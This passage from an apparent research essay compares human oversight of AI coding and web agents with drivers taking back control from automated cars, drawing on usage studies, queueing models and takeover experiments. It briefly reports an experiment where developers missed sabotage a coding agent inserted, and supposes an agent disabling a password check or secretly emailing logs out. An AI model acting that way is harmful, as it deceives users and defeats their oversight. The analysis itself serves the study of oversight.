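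Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise as they gain experience, from checking each action beforehand, which leaves little need to interrupt, to letting the agent work and stepping in when something looks wrong. This is plausible, but experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, and some may have turned on automatic approval because they were tired of the prompts. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been different to begin with than those who gave up after ten.

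To interrupt an agent at the right moment, a user has to be watching it or checking on it. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed developers, 57% of whom reported that they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. The most common reasons for stepping in were that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or had changed more than they asked (51%). These developers are closer to the driver of a level 2 car, who must watch the road throughout, than to a level 3 driver who has been answering email and has to return to driving.

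Agents also stop on their own. Anthropic found that Claude Code paused to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and that it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of cases). It also stopped to clarify a vague request (13%), ask for missing passwords or access (12%), and get approval (11%).

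Users made 32% of their interruptions to correct the agent or supply missing technical context, and 17% because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. They made only 7% to take the next step themselves, which every driver in a takeover experiment has to do.

In Baumann and colleagues' data, by contrast, agents rarely stopped to ask, and users made up for it by interrupting in 4.5% of turns. In another 45.7% of turns, users sent a correction, a rejection or a report of a failure, usually after the agent had stopped. The two datasets cover different users and partly different agents, so they don't show that agents have started asking less.

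If interruptions and questions are both this uncommon, most turns must end because the agent treats the work as finished. So the person usually returns to completed work that is waiting for review, and the hand-back sets no deadline for reviewing it.

### Taking control on a web page

Usage logs from coding show when people interrupt an agent but little about what they do next. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded both for an agent that operates a browser. Twenty people each completed 20 tasks with it. Half of the tasks were assigned, such as finding a round trip from Phoenix to Miami for under $2,000, and participants chose the other half. The agent highlighted each action before taking it, and the user could let it continue, pause it or act instead.

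Guo and colleagues calculated four measures for each user:

- **Frequency** is the number of times the user took control, divided by the total number of actions.
- **Intensity** is the number of actions by the user divided by the number by the agent.
- **Position** is how far through the task the user's actions came on average, where 1 is the last action.
- **Handback rate** is the share of interventions after which the agent took at least one more action. Here control passes from the person to the agent, the opposite direction from a hand-back by a car.

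Suppose a task takes ten actions, and the user takes the fifth, sixth and tenth. The user took control twice, so the frequency is 2/10, or 0.2. The intensity is 3/7, or 0.43, and the position is the average of 0.5, 0.6 and 1, which is 0.7. The agent acted again after only one of the two interventions, so the handback rate is 0.5.

Guo and colleagues then used a clustering algorithm to sort the users into four types:

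| Type | How often they took control | When | How often control returned to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands-off | Rarely or never | No clear pattern | Too few cases |
| Collaborative | Selectively | Earlier | Usually |
| Hands-on | Often | Fairly late | Sometimes |
| Takeover | Seldom | Late | Seldom |

The paper reports handback rates only as low, medium or high. The algorithm was set to produce four groups, and would have done so even if the users had varied smoothly. With 20 users, the groups average only five members each. The handback rate also depends on timing, because a user who makes the last click of a purchase can't return control to the agent, however happy they are with it.

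Still, the types include users who took control only briefly, made a quick correction and let the agent carry on. They are more like the driver Janssen and colleagues imagined changing the cruise control in heavy rain than like the drivers in takeover experiments.

These web users passed control back and forth within a single task, which they were probably watching the whole time, so this alternation is not interleaving in the driving sense. The assigned tasks took 117 seconds on average, including 24 seconds when the user was acting, so users hardly had time to leave the task.

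Users stepped in to correct errors, to get past obstacles such as drop-down menus, and to state preferences that they hadn't thought to mention. Someone who asked the agent to buy toothpaste might not realize they cared about the brand until the agent picked the wrong one. This last kind of intervention has no obvious parallel in driving, because drivers usually know where they want to go before they set off.

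Predicting when people will step in is hard. Guo and colleagues trained language models to do so and tested them on 251 steps, at 37 of which people had intervened. Going by the published rates, their best model flagged about 16 steps and was correct on about eight of them, so it missed about 29 interventions. Sixteen people nevertheless rated an agent that used such predictions 36.8% higher than the original participants had rated the agent without them. Only four of the 16 had used both versions.

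### Too long to watch, too short to leave

Many agent runs are long enough to be boring but too short to get other work done. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) call these intervals micro-waits. They interviewed 12 regular users of agents at a large technology company: four software engineers, four people in design roles and four researchers. Each described two or three recent waits in detail, which is better evidence than what people say they usually do.

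The interviewees had trouble deciding whether to stay because they couldn't tell how long a run would take. One said an agent might finish "within five seconds, or like an hour". Ten of the 12 often watched the agent to catch mistakes. One had stopped a run after noticing the agent was looking in the wrong folder. But watching often felt like a waste of time, and people found the agent's running account of its reasoning hard to follow. One interviewee often missed the end of a run even while watching for it.

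Leaving the run also caused problems. Eleven people had switched to other work, and seven had used their phones or social media. They often stayed away longer than they intended. Some wanted to plan their next instruction while they waited, but they had to open another window to write anything down or ask a question, and then they could no longer see the run.

Pu and colleagues therefore built Sidecar, a side chat in the same browser tab as the agent. Sidecar reads the agent's work as it happens and lists decisions that the user never specified, such as the formula for how many dishes a potluck needs. It also suggests ideas to explore. The user can ask it questions or use it to draft the next instruction, but Sidecar can't change the agent's work, and nothing reaches the agent until the user sends it.

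Sixteen people tried Sidecar, half of them making web applications and half generating videos. Each did one task with Sidecar and one without, spending about 15 minutes on each. They could do whatever they normally would while waiting, as long as they kept the agent's page open. The median wait was 72 seconds with Sidecar and 76 without.

| | Without Sidecar | With Sidecar |
|---|---|---|
| Waits in which the person left the tab | 26 of 56 | 7 of 63 |
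| Share of waiting time on other tabs | 35% | 13% |
| Attention drifted from the task (1 to 7) | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| Made progress during the wait (1 to 7) | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Felt involved in what the AI was doing (1 to 7) | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| Understood what the AI was doing (1 to 7) | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Mental demand (1 to 7) | 2.5 | 5.0 |

All the differences in ratings were statistically significant except the one for understanding. So Sidecar kept people close to the agent and made them feel more involved, but the trial didn't establish that they knew more about what it was doing. Six participants did say they discovered unwanted decisions during the run, and one stopped a run early after a warning from Sidecar.

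Sidecar also doubled participants' mental workload on the seven-point scale. They had to interpret each suggestion and work out how it related to the main task. One participant was comfortable thinking a single step ahead, but new suggestions kept arriving while they were still following up the last one. Some of the extra effort may have gone into learning an unfamiliar tool, and some was useful thought about the task. But Sidecar also takes up some of the waiting time that people could use to rest.

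The time on other tabs understates how much people's attention wandered. One participant picked up a phone because it left the agent visible on the screen, and this would have been logged as staying on the agent's tab. Five participants said they were interested partly because Sidecar was new, so its effect might fade over weeks of use.

### Two things to keep an eye on

Pu and colleagues argue that someone who turns to their email while an agent runs must keep track of both, because the agent may finish, get stuck or need an answer at any moment. In an ordinary interruption, the main difficulty comes when the person returns. Six of the 16 participants described having to break off a side task to check on the agent. One said, "you're constantly checking — your vigilance is everywhere."

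The interviews are good evidence that people feel this way, but the logs provide less evidence of how they act. Without Sidecar, participants stayed on the agent's tab in 30 of 56 waits, so they had no second window to watch during those waits. Pu and colleagues counted how often people left the tab but did not report how often they looked back before the agent had finished.

The extra duty may also come from poor alerts rather than from working with agents as such. If people could rely on an alert whenever the agent finished or got stuck, they could forget about the agent until then. Gold and colleagues told the drivers in their takeover experiment that the system was flawless, so those drivers had less reason to keep checking the road. An agent's user often has no such assurance, so the user's position is less like the driver's than premise 3 requires.

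The two duties also arise before a hand-back, so they are part of periodic checking, which can come before either kind of switch. The claim by Pu and colleagues is therefore compatible with both switching models, and we can't tell from their results which one fits better.

The other studies of agent users described here can't either, because none was designed to test the ten driving stages. Anthropic recorded when a turn ended but not when the user came back to it. Guo and colleagues recorded clicks but not glances. None of the studies varied how long people had to respond. A direct test would give people other work, have an agent ask for a decision within 30 seconds, within five minutes or with no deadline, and log every switch between the two tasks. If people went back to their own work more often when they had more time to respond, the main driving result would also hold for people using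 agents.

### Several agents at once

Some people fill the wait by starting another agent. Johnston and colleagues found that more than 10% of Codex users run three or more agents simultaneously at some point each week. In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers and researchers at their own organization who regularly worked with several agents at once. The interviewees estimated that they spent an average of 45% of their coding time with several agents and 49% with one. Eight usually ran three.

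Ten interviewees arranged their screens so that they could see every agent at a glance. They looked at an agent when it finished, asked a question, hit an error or took suspiciously long, but they still missed things, most often questions and errors. Some discovered that an agent had been waiting for an answer. Interviewees also forgot what they had asked for, and seven kept written logs of each agent's decisions and results.

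Long and colleagues then built ParallelPilot, which runs alongside a developer's usual tools. It plans which jobs can run at the same time without conflicting, keeps a record of each agent's work, and shows on a dashboard which agents are running, finished or waiting for an answer. Sixteen developers, most of them fairly new to running several agents, tried it. They had 20 minutes to complete six tickets (small programming jobs) with ParallelPilot and 20 minutes to complete six others without it.

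| | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tickets completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Noticed when agents finished or needed help (1 to 7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Felt in control (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Succeeded in redirecting the agent (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

With ParallelPilot, developers completed 63% more tickets per minute and 36% more in total. But 14 of the 16 finished all six tickets, so some might have completed more if they had been given more. Participants also did not have to review the code, and reviewing is the part of the job most likely to slow them down in practice.

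The changes in perceived control and in successful redirection were not significant. With only 16 people, the trial could have missed a modest improvement, but they were much better at noticing the agents' needs. A user can know that an agent has stopped without knowing whether its approach is sound.

Some participants thought the dashboard made them less familiar with the work. Without it, they had to piece together what each agent was doing every time they returned, which helped them remember. One participant said ParallelPilot made them less likely to inspect the agent's work closely and more inclined to keep going. A tool that makes returning easier may therefore remove some of the practice that prepares people to intervene.

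### How many agents one person can supervise

Researchers who study robots have a formula for how many machines one person can handle. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich called this number the fan-out in the early 2000s. It depends on the neglect time, NT, which is how long a robot can work usefully without attention, and on the interaction time, IT, which is how long the person must then spend on it:

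fan-out = NT / IT + 1

Each robot's cycle lasts NT + IT and takes up IT of the person's time. The person is fully occupied when the number of robots multiplied by IT equals the cycle length. Dividing both sides by IT gives the formula.

Suppose a coding agent works alone for 12 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of attention. The fan-out is 12/3 + 1, or 5. The person spends 3 minutes on each agent in turn and finishes with the fifth at minute 15, just as the first completes its 12 minutes alone.

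Mary Cummings and others later added the waiting time, WT. A robot may wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs help:

fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

With one minute of waiting, the fan-out falls to 12/(3 + 1) + 1, or 4.

This version counts each minute an agent waits as a minute of the person's attention. That is reasonable if the person spends the minute working out what the agent has done. If the agent waits unnoticed while the person attends to another one, the person could still handle five agents, but each would get less done. The lower number then reflects how much agent idle time the person is willing to accept.

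A person can keep up with three agents only if each works alone for at least twice as long as it needs attention. If the agents' turns lasted 45 seconds, the median for Claude Code, the person would have about 22 seconds for each visit. Anthropic put the average output after each instruction at 2,400 words. Reading that would take ten minutes at 238 words a minute, the average speed that Long and colleagues cite. People who run three agents must therefore be skipping most of the output, giving the agents longer tasks or leaving them idle.

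### Switching tasks or serving a queue

The formula also assumes that agents need attention at regular intervals. In practice, three might stop at once and then none for ten minutes. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, can deal with this. The agents are like factory machines that stop from time to time, and the person is the only mechanic.

In the table, an agent still works alone for an average of 12 minutes and then needs an average of 3 minutes of attention, but both times vary at random. They follow an exponential distribution, a standard assumption in which short times are common and long ones rare. The table also assumes that the person deals with one agent at a time and notices every request immediately.

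| Agents | Share of time the person is busy | Average wait for attention | Requests handled per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | None | 4.0 |
| 2 | 38% | 0.6 min | 7.7 |
| 3 | 55% | 1.4 min | 11.0 |
| 4 | 69% | 2.4 min | 13.8 |
| 5 | 80% | 3.7 min | 16.0 |

With perfectly regular timing, five agents would keep the person busy all the time, and no agent would have to wait. With random timing, the person is free for a fifth of the time, yet each agent waits nearly four minutes on average. With four agents the average wait is 2.4 minutes, and adding this to the fan-out formula gives a limit of 12/(3 + 2.4) + 1, or about 3.2, so four agents are too many. Three agents are still within the limit when their waits are included.

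A queue describes the overall work of a person with several agents better than either switching model does. Interleaving and sequential switching both end with the person settled in one task, such as driving. But a person who answers one agent sets it running again and moves on to the next, so they have no task to settle into. A log of their window changes might look like interleaving even if they finished each request before starting another. Long and colleagues use the same idea when they describe sorting out which agent needs help as creating an "actionable queue".

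A queueing model adds little when a person works with a single agent, because no other agents are waiting and the delay depends on when the person notices the request and what else they are doing. The switching models are more useful in this case, and they can also describe how someone moves between two agents in a larger group. For instance, a user might glance at one agent's new question, return to a half-finished review of the other's work, and then answer the question.

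Real use also differs from the simple queue. Users overlook requests, so an agent may be waiting without their knowledge. They check on agents that haven't asked for anything, and they may answer an important request before an older one. A change by one agent can create work for another.

The time each agent needs from its user probably isn't fixed either. One interviewee had forgotten what they told an agent by the time they got back to it. The longer an agent waits, the more its user has to reconstruct, and the longer every other agent then waits.

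## Where driving and software oversight make different demands

An agent's user works out what happened mainly by reading, while a driver called back to the wheel reads almost nothing but has to control a moving car within seconds. According to premise 4, the stages and timings of a driver's return to control can still predict how people return to overseeing an agent. Nobody has run the same experiment on drivers and agent users, so the best available test is to compare the two jobs one demand at a time and work out how each difference should affect interleaving.

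### Hands, feet and a steering wheel

To take over a car, drivers must move their hands and feet to the controls and then operate the controls accurately. Distraction seems to have little effect on how fast they reach the controls. In *What determines the take-over time?*, Zeeb, Buchner and Schrauf (2015) studied 89 drivers who typed text or searched the internet on the central display of a simulated car while it drove itself. The drivers then had to brake because a broken-down vehicle appeared in their lane and traffic blocked the lane beside them. The researchers sorted the drivers into three groups by how they divided their gaze during the minute before the takeover request.

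All three groups touched the wheel at about the same time, after 1.14 seconds on average. But the drivers who had looked at the road least began braking later than those who had looked at it most (after 2.31 seconds against 1.63) and crashed more often (45% against 15%). Zeeb and colleagues conclude that takeover time depends mainly on thinking rather than moving. However, their drivers operated the display with a knob and had nothing to put down, so someone holding a tablet would need longer.

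Zhang and colleagues list perceiving, understanding and deciding as stages separate from moving the hands and feet. If people went through these stages one after another, overseeing software instead of driving would save them a second or more, because they wouldn't have to move their hands back to a steering wheel. Zeeb and colleagues argue that people look and think while they move, in which case the saving is much smaller.

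Drivers can also be physically ready well before they know what is around them. In *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)*, Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath tested 60 people in a simulator, some of whom played Tetris while the car drove itself. After a highly distracting drive, 90% had their hands and feet in place within 6 to 7 seconds and had switched off the automation within 7 to 8, but it took 12 to 15 seconds before 90% had checked a mirror and the speedometer.

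Using the controls accurately is a separate problem, because the same turn of the wheel has more effect at higher speeds. Russell, Harbott and colleagues (2016), in *Motor learning affects Car-To-Driver handover in automated vehicles*, imitated a change of speed by altering the steering of a real car on a track. Kubota (2016) describes the procedure in Stanford News. Each of the 22 drivers steered through a 15-second course with one lane change, and the car then drove itself back to the start. After four runs, the researchers changed the steering ratio from 15:1 to 2:1, so the same movement of the steering wheel turned the road wheels 7.5 times as far.

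The researchers had warned the drivers about the new steering and let them try it on the straight, but the drivers' lane changes were still unsteady. When the original steering returned ten runs later, they turned the wheel too little. Knowing about the change was not enough, because they had to learn it by steering. According to *Drivers Fail To Calibrate To Optic Flow Speed Changes During Automated Driving* (Mole, Markkula and colleagues, 2019), drivers needed one to two minutes to readapt, which would be four to eight runs. They did not need this time when the change was in how heavy the wheel felt.

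Looking at the road may not help with this kind of learning. Mole and colleagues had 20 people steer around simulated bends after 10 to 12 seconds of automated driving. They made the ground appear to move past 50% faster or slower than it should, without changing the car's real speed. When they did this while people were steering, the car's average position differed by about 10 cm between the fast and slow conditions. When they did it only while the car was steering itself, there was no reliable difference. People had apparently not adjusted to what they saw until they were in control. But ten seconds is a short time to adjust, and the result might differ after half an hour.

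These aftereffects can be small when drivers have time to prepare. In *Automation Aftereffects* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2022), 17 Volvo employees drove through a set of cones on a test track, both after driving manually and after letting the car drive. The takeover request came 9 to 11 seconds before the first cone. Most drivers had their hands on the wheel and the automation off within 3 seconds, and nobody crashed. They began steering slightly earlier after automated driving than after manual driving, but they also reached a higher speed (about 68 km/h, compared with 65 km/h after manual driving) and cornered a little harder. They had practised on the cones beforehand and the car's steering never changed, so this was an easier test than Russell and colleagues' lane change.

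Regular spells of steering may help too. In *Keeping the driver in the loop in conditionally automated driving*, Dillmann, den Hartigh and colleagues (2021) gave 88 drivers a letter-and-number task, either on the windscreen or on a tablet near the gear lever. Some of them also had to take over and drive for about 30 seconds on four occasions. All the drivers then came upon two crashed cars on a bend. Those who had the windscreen task and the spells of driving switched off the automation 0.55 seconds sooner than those who had the tablet task and no spells of driving, and their steering varied 37% less. However, each spell also gave drivers practice at taking over, so the benefit may not come from staying in practice at steering.

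Someone who types or clicks doesn't have to readjust to the controls, as a driver may, because the "approve" button works the same way after an hour as after a minute. The nearest equivalent is an agent that has moved from a test database to the live one, so the same command now has a different effect. But the user can correct for that by reading one line on the screen, whereas Russell and colleagues' drivers misjudged the new steering even though they knew about it.

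Based on the physical difference alone, agent users should therefore interleave more than drivers. A driver must stop going back and forth early enough to put the tablet down and get a feel for the car, whereas an agent's user can return to a report until the moment of clicking. The click takes no preparation, so nothing physical delays a user who decides too early. Some errors carry over from driving. Four drivers in Pipkorn and colleagues' study failed to switch off the automation at the first attempt because they clicked the buttons instead of holding them down for 0.6 seconds. A confusing permission screen could cause the same kind of mistake.

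### A glance at the road and a page of text

Interleaving helps a driver only if short looks at the road are useful, and they appear to be. In Zeeb and colleagues' experiment, the average look at the road lasted 0.6 seconds. The group that checked the road most often did so about 12 times a minute, for a total of only about 8 seconds, and braked soonest. These drivers may also have been more careful in other ways.

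The average adult reads about two words of English non-fiction in 0.6 seconds. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, combined 190 studies and put the average at 238 words a minute, with most adults between 175 and 300. People who read English as a second language are slower.

Long and colleagues compare this reading speed with an output of 3,200 words, which they describe as the result of a single user task. The number comes from Anthropic, but it applies only to sessions in which the user appeared to be an expert. The table shows how long it would take to read the full output once in those sessions and in others.

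| Output after one instruction | At 175 words a minute | At 238 | At 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice sessions, 600 words | 3.4 min | 2.5 min | 2.0 min |
| All sessions, 2,400 words | 13.7 min | 10.1 min | 8.0 min |
| Expert sessions, 3,200 words | 18.3 min | 13.4 min | 10.7 min |

An expert would need about 13 minutes just to read the output, while drivers in the interleaving experiments had 10 to 30 seconds for the whole takeover. In 30 seconds, the expert could read about 120 words, or less than 4% of the output.

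These times assume that the user reads everything once, which few people do. Some of the output may be code, which people probably read more slowly than prose, and some of it doesn't need reading at all. But skipping ahead has limits. Brysbaert found no evidence that people have different reading speeds for different purposes, except that reading a text differs from scanning it for particular words. An older estimate by Carver put scanning at 650 words a minute. At that speed, 3,200 words would still take almost five minutes, and the user would find particular words without following what the agent did. A search function is much faster, but the user has to know what to search for.

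Watching the agent work doesn't solve the problem either, because a user who tries to read everything as it appears immediately falls behind. Long and colleagues cite a measurement in which coding agents produced 34 to 47 tokens (word fragments) a second, while an average adult reads about 5.3.

They also cite an experiment with more than 100 developers, 94% of whom failed to notice sabotage that a coding agent had inserted. Even when a monitor displayed an explicit warning, 56% accepted the malicious code. The most common failing was barely reviewing the code. Sabotage is harder to find than an honest mistake, so we can't use the 94% figure to estimate how often developers miss everyday errors, but the result suggests that a quick look at an agent's work can miss something serious.

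Agent users should therefore make two kinds of visit. They can see at a glance whether the agent is running, finished or waiting, and they can fit glances into other work as drivers do. Judging the agent's work takes longer. In expert sessions, the agent produced 3,200 words over about 12 actions, or roughly 270 words per action. If users read the text from one action at a time and returned to their own work in between, each visit would last a little over a minute, more than 100 times as long as a driver's look at the road. That would still be interleaving, but a minute is long enough to forget the next sentence of a report they are writing. Users who find this disruptive would do better to read everything in one sitting, which is sequential switching.

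To find out whether people review an agent's work by interleaving, researchers would need to separate visits of a second or two from visits long enough to read something.

### Cars keep moving, but many agents can wait

At 130 km/h, a car travels almost 20 metres in the 0.55 seconds that separated Dillmann and colleagues' best- and worst-prepared drivers. An agent that has stopped to ask permission waits for an answer, so its user can put off reading the record, or spend 13 minutes on it, without the question changing.

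The finding that more time leads to more interleaving can't simply be extrapolated to unlimited time. The longest budget in those experiments was 30 seconds, and all the drivers knew they would soon have to drive. One reason to look up from an email is to check how much time is left, which a user whose agent has stopped safely doesn't need to know. Such a user may finish the section they are writing before turning to the agent, as Iqbal and Horvitz's office workers may have done with the emails they left for seven minutes. Having no time limit should therefore lead to less interleaving, the opposite of the effect expected from having no steering wheel.

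But stopping the agent doesn't always stop everything else:

| Hand-back | What continues while the agent waits | Time available to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Routine permission request | Nothing that matters | Unlimited |
| Question during a live incident | The incident | No fixed limit, but delay gets more costly |
| Question before an irreversible action | Usually nothing | Unlimited until the user approves |
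| Irreversible action without a question | The agent, because it isn't waiting | Until the action, which the user may not see coming |
| Question during a session that will expire | The timer | Fixed and often known |

A live incident might be an online shop that has gone down. The agent repairing it stops to ask whether it may restore last night's backup, which would erase today's orders. The shop loses sales every minute, but the user has no fixed deadline like the one a driver faces when a lane ends. This is the most demanding of the cases here, because the user is under time pressure, like a driver, and also has a record to read. A few seconds won't be enough to read it, and taking 13 minutes may lose the shop too many sales.

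When an agent is about to take an irreversible action, such as emailing 10,000 customers, the time a user has to step in depends on whether the agent asks for approval first. If it does, the user can take as long as they like to read the draft, and switching between the draft and other work does no harm. Once they approve it, they can't correct it. A weak first action matters less in a car, because a driver who takes over badly can often still steer back into the lane. If the agent doesn't ask, the user has to notice and interrupt before it sends the email, and probably doesn't know when that will be.

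An expiring session is the closest software equivalent to a driving takeover with a time budget. Suppose an airline's website holds a fare for 15 minutes while the agent asks the user which of two flights to book. This meets the conditions for a time budget because the deadline is exact, the agent could display it, and the page stays usable until then. Missing the deadline means searching again and perhaps paying more, which is much less serious than a crash. If the driving result carries over to agents at all, it should appear in cases like this.

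A safe pause can become less safe over time, because a colleague or another agent may edit the same files while the first agent waits. Long and colleagues' interviewees tried to prevent such conflicts by keeping their agents' work separate. Without that separation, the user may approve a change that made sense an hour ago but now overwrites someone else's work.

### The present scene and the history behind it

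A driver who takes over on a motorway needs to know where the other vehicles are, how fast they are moving and what the road ahead is like. Most of what the driver needs to know is visible from the seat. The driver rarely needs to know how the car got into the middle lane, though earlier events sometimes matter, such as a skid a minute before that revealed ice.

A user can't always tell from the current state of software whether an agent did something wrong while working on it. Suppose an agent was told to fix a login page and the page now works. The agent may have fixed the fault, or it may have switched off the password check. The user could find out by examining the code. But if the agent also emailed the error log to an outside address, the user won't find that in the code, because the action left no trace in the files. The user would need a record of what the agent did.

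The user may also need to know the reasons for the agent's decisions. If the agent replaced one software library with another, the user can't tell from the change whether the first had a security flaw, had an unsuitable licence or failed to install. Each reason would call for a different response. The agent may explain its choice, but the reasoning that AI models write out is becoming a less complete record of how they reach their decisions.

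A longer absence should affect the two jobs differently, because the agent's history grows and the traffic scene doesn't. Pipkorn and colleagues' drivers took over after either 4.5 or 14 minutes of automated driving. The extra 9.5 minutes added about half a second to the takeover, mostly because four drivers had trouble with the buttons. Pipkorn and colleagues cite another experiment in which 50 extra minutes also added half a second. A driver who has been away for an hour may be somewhat less vigilant, but still has only one road to look at. If an agent produces output at a steady rate, an hour of work could leave its user 12 times as much to read as five minutes of work.

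Driving research therefore gives no reason to expect that users need a fixed amount of time to get oriented when they take over from an agent. The time should depend on how much has happened since the user last understood the work. Someone who read the record ten minutes ago needs to read only the last ten minutes of it. Periodic checks can therefore reduce how much a user has left to read, whereas in a car they keep the driver's picture of the traffic up to date.

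Interleaving is in one way easier when reading an agent's log than when driving, because the log remains an accurate description of what happened. A driver has to look again before acting, since what they saw five seconds ago may be wrong by now. A user can read as far as the sixth action, write an email and continue from the seventh, but they may forget how the first six fitted together. Long and colleagues' interviewees had this difficulty with the agents they ran in parallel and struggled to recover the context after an interruption. Reading in instalments should work best when the actions are fairly independent, such as 12 corrections to 12 separate pages, and worst when each action makes sense only in the light of the one before.

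### Sharing a screen

Texting and driving compete for the eyes and hands. Zeeb and colleagues draw on threaded cognition, Dario Salvucci and Niels Taatgen's theory that people can pursue several goals at once without interference unless the goals need the same mental, perceptual or physical resource at the same time. A driver can plan the next sentence of a message while watching an empty road, but can't look at the phone and the road at once.

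Someone who writes a report while overseeing an agent may do both on one screen with one keyboard. They can switch with a keystroke and have no tablet to put down. But both jobs involve reading text, holding details in memory and deciding what to write. According to the same theory, the two jobs should interfere with each other more than a message and an empty road do. Users may therefore find it easy to start interleaving but gain little from it.

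When the agent's window opens on top of the report on a shared screen, it also hides the half-written sentence that would have reminded the user where to continue, whereas a driver's tablet stays where the driver left it. A second monitor would keep the sentence visible, but the two tasks would still compete because both require reading and memory.

In Dillmann and colleagues' experiment, drivers with the task on the windscreen put their hands on the wheel sooner than drivers with the tablet, although both groups were concentrating on letters and numbers. Similarly, placing a small status sign beside the user's own text might help them notice that an agent has stopped, but it wouldn't help them understand why.

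Researchers could test this argument with people who are cooking or folding laundry while an agent works. Their hands are full, so they should be slower to reach the keyboard than someone at a desk. But they should be better able to read the agent's record in instalments, because their other task involves no reading and so doesn't use the same kind of memory. If they have just as much trouble doing this, competition between two reading tasks matters less than the argument suggests.

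### Helping a robotaxi without driving it

Remote assistance for driverless vehicles is a useful test case because a person helps a car on the road without steering it. When a robotaxi meets something its software can't interpret with confidence, such as an unusual road closure, it can send a question to a person in an office. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes how this works at the largest American operator. The helpers answer specific requests rather than watching the cars continuously, and the car's software can use or reject their advice.

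Several companies gave more detail in letters to the US senator Edward Markey in early 2026. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless lorries, wrote that its helpers can't steer, brake or accelerate. If none of them responds, the lorry carries out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. May Mobility's helpers can suggest a driving choice or approve one that the vehicle has proposed, much as a user approves a coding agent's next command. Tesla does allow remote driving, but only as a last resort and at no more than 10 miles an hour.

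Waymo wrote in its letter that requests are answered in "a matter of seconds" on average, including the time the helper needs to review the situation. It also wrote that the car keeps driving itself in the meantime and usually resolves the question before anyone answers. The company gave no exact average in that passage.

People who help driverless cars without driving them can respond about as fast as drivers do. This suggests that the lack of a steering wheel is not what makes oversight of agents slow. The helpers are probably fast because they get a narrow question about a scene they can see. They don't need to know where the passenger got in or why the car chose this street. A coding agent's permission request can be just as narrow, for example when it asks to create a folder, and users may then answer in seconds too. Requests that depend on earlier work should take minutes.

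The difference greatly affects how many machines one person can look after. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 helpers on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. If each request took 10 seconds, then by the fan-out formula a helper could keep up with 43 cars if each drove for 7 minutes between requests. Someone who needed 13.4 minutes to read each agent's output could keep up with 43 agents only if each worked alone for more than nine hours. The comparison is rough because not all the cars are on the road at once and some helpers do other work, such as dealing with collisions.

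A fast answer can also be wrong. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, describes a National Transportation Safety Board investigation that found a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote helper. All the companies had assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. His office could not say whether the error came from a delayed picture, the helper's knowledge of American traffic rules or something else. None of the companies would disclose how often their helpers step in, so outsiders cannot work out how common such errors are.

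The incident is a warning against relying on an agent to catch its user's mistakes. A user might approve a risky command because they assume the agent wouldn't propose anything dangerous, while the agent takes the approval as permission to go ahead, so neither examines the command properly.

Robotaxi helpers can't show whether people still interleave when they don't have to steer, because the helpers have no other task to go back to. They wait in a pool for the next request, and Aurora limits personal device use and irrelevant conversation in its helpers' workspace. To test this, a company would have to give some helpers ordinary office work between requests and record how they moved between the two. That test would be better controlled than a comparison of drivers with programmers, since the scene and the questions would stay the same.

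### What remains without the steering

Some driving results don't depend on steering. In Zeeb and colleagues' experiment, drivers who had been watching the road had an advantage even though their hands reached the wheel no sooner, so the advantage must have come from what they saw and understood. We have good reason to expect the same advantage for users who have followed an agent's work. Like drivers, users can also be ready to act before they know what to do. That gap could be even wider for users, because clicking "approve" is quicker than taking the wheel and the agent's record takes longer to absorb than the road.

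The case for applying the link between time and interleaving to software oversight is weaker. The link depends on a deadline and a competing task, and many hand-backs from agents have no deadline. When both are present, as in the airline fare example, the lack of a steering wheel is no reason to expect a different result, but the amount people have to read might change it.

The case for applying driving research to software oversight is weakest for the measured times. Time budgets of 7 or 10 seconds and buffers of 5 or 6 seconds come from experiments in which people had to see a road and then steer or brake. Subtracting the time spent steering wouldn't give the time a software user needs. A user may still need only seconds to answer a narrow question about something visible, but might need about a minute of reading if the question depends on one earlier action, and about 13 minutes if it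 depends on a whole expert-length turn. Those reading times are estimates from reading speed, and only timing real users would show how much of the record they actually need.

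## What a long absence from control does to the person who returns

Interleaving and sequential switching both describe what people do after they are asked to take back control. In the interleaving experiments, people had been away from the controls for only 60 to 100 seconds at a time before that request. Someone who has left most of their coding to an agent for a year may have lost some of their skill as well as their place in the work.

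### The irony of automation

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) explains how automation can erode the skills of the people who have to step in when it fails. She was writing mainly about industrial process plants, where designers automated whatever they could and left the operator to watch the system and take over in abnormal conditions. Those conditions call for more skill than usual, but the operator gets little practice because the automation does the everyday work.

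Manual skill fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct. After a long spell of monitoring, the experienced operator may perform like the inexperienced one, and may be unable to tell whether a strange reading comes from a fault or from their own clumsy correction. They also find it harder to recall how the process behaves, because they seldom use that knowledge.

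Operators also need to know what the plant is doing now. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. They used that time to make predictions and decisions that would help them later. An operator who has to act at once can't do this.

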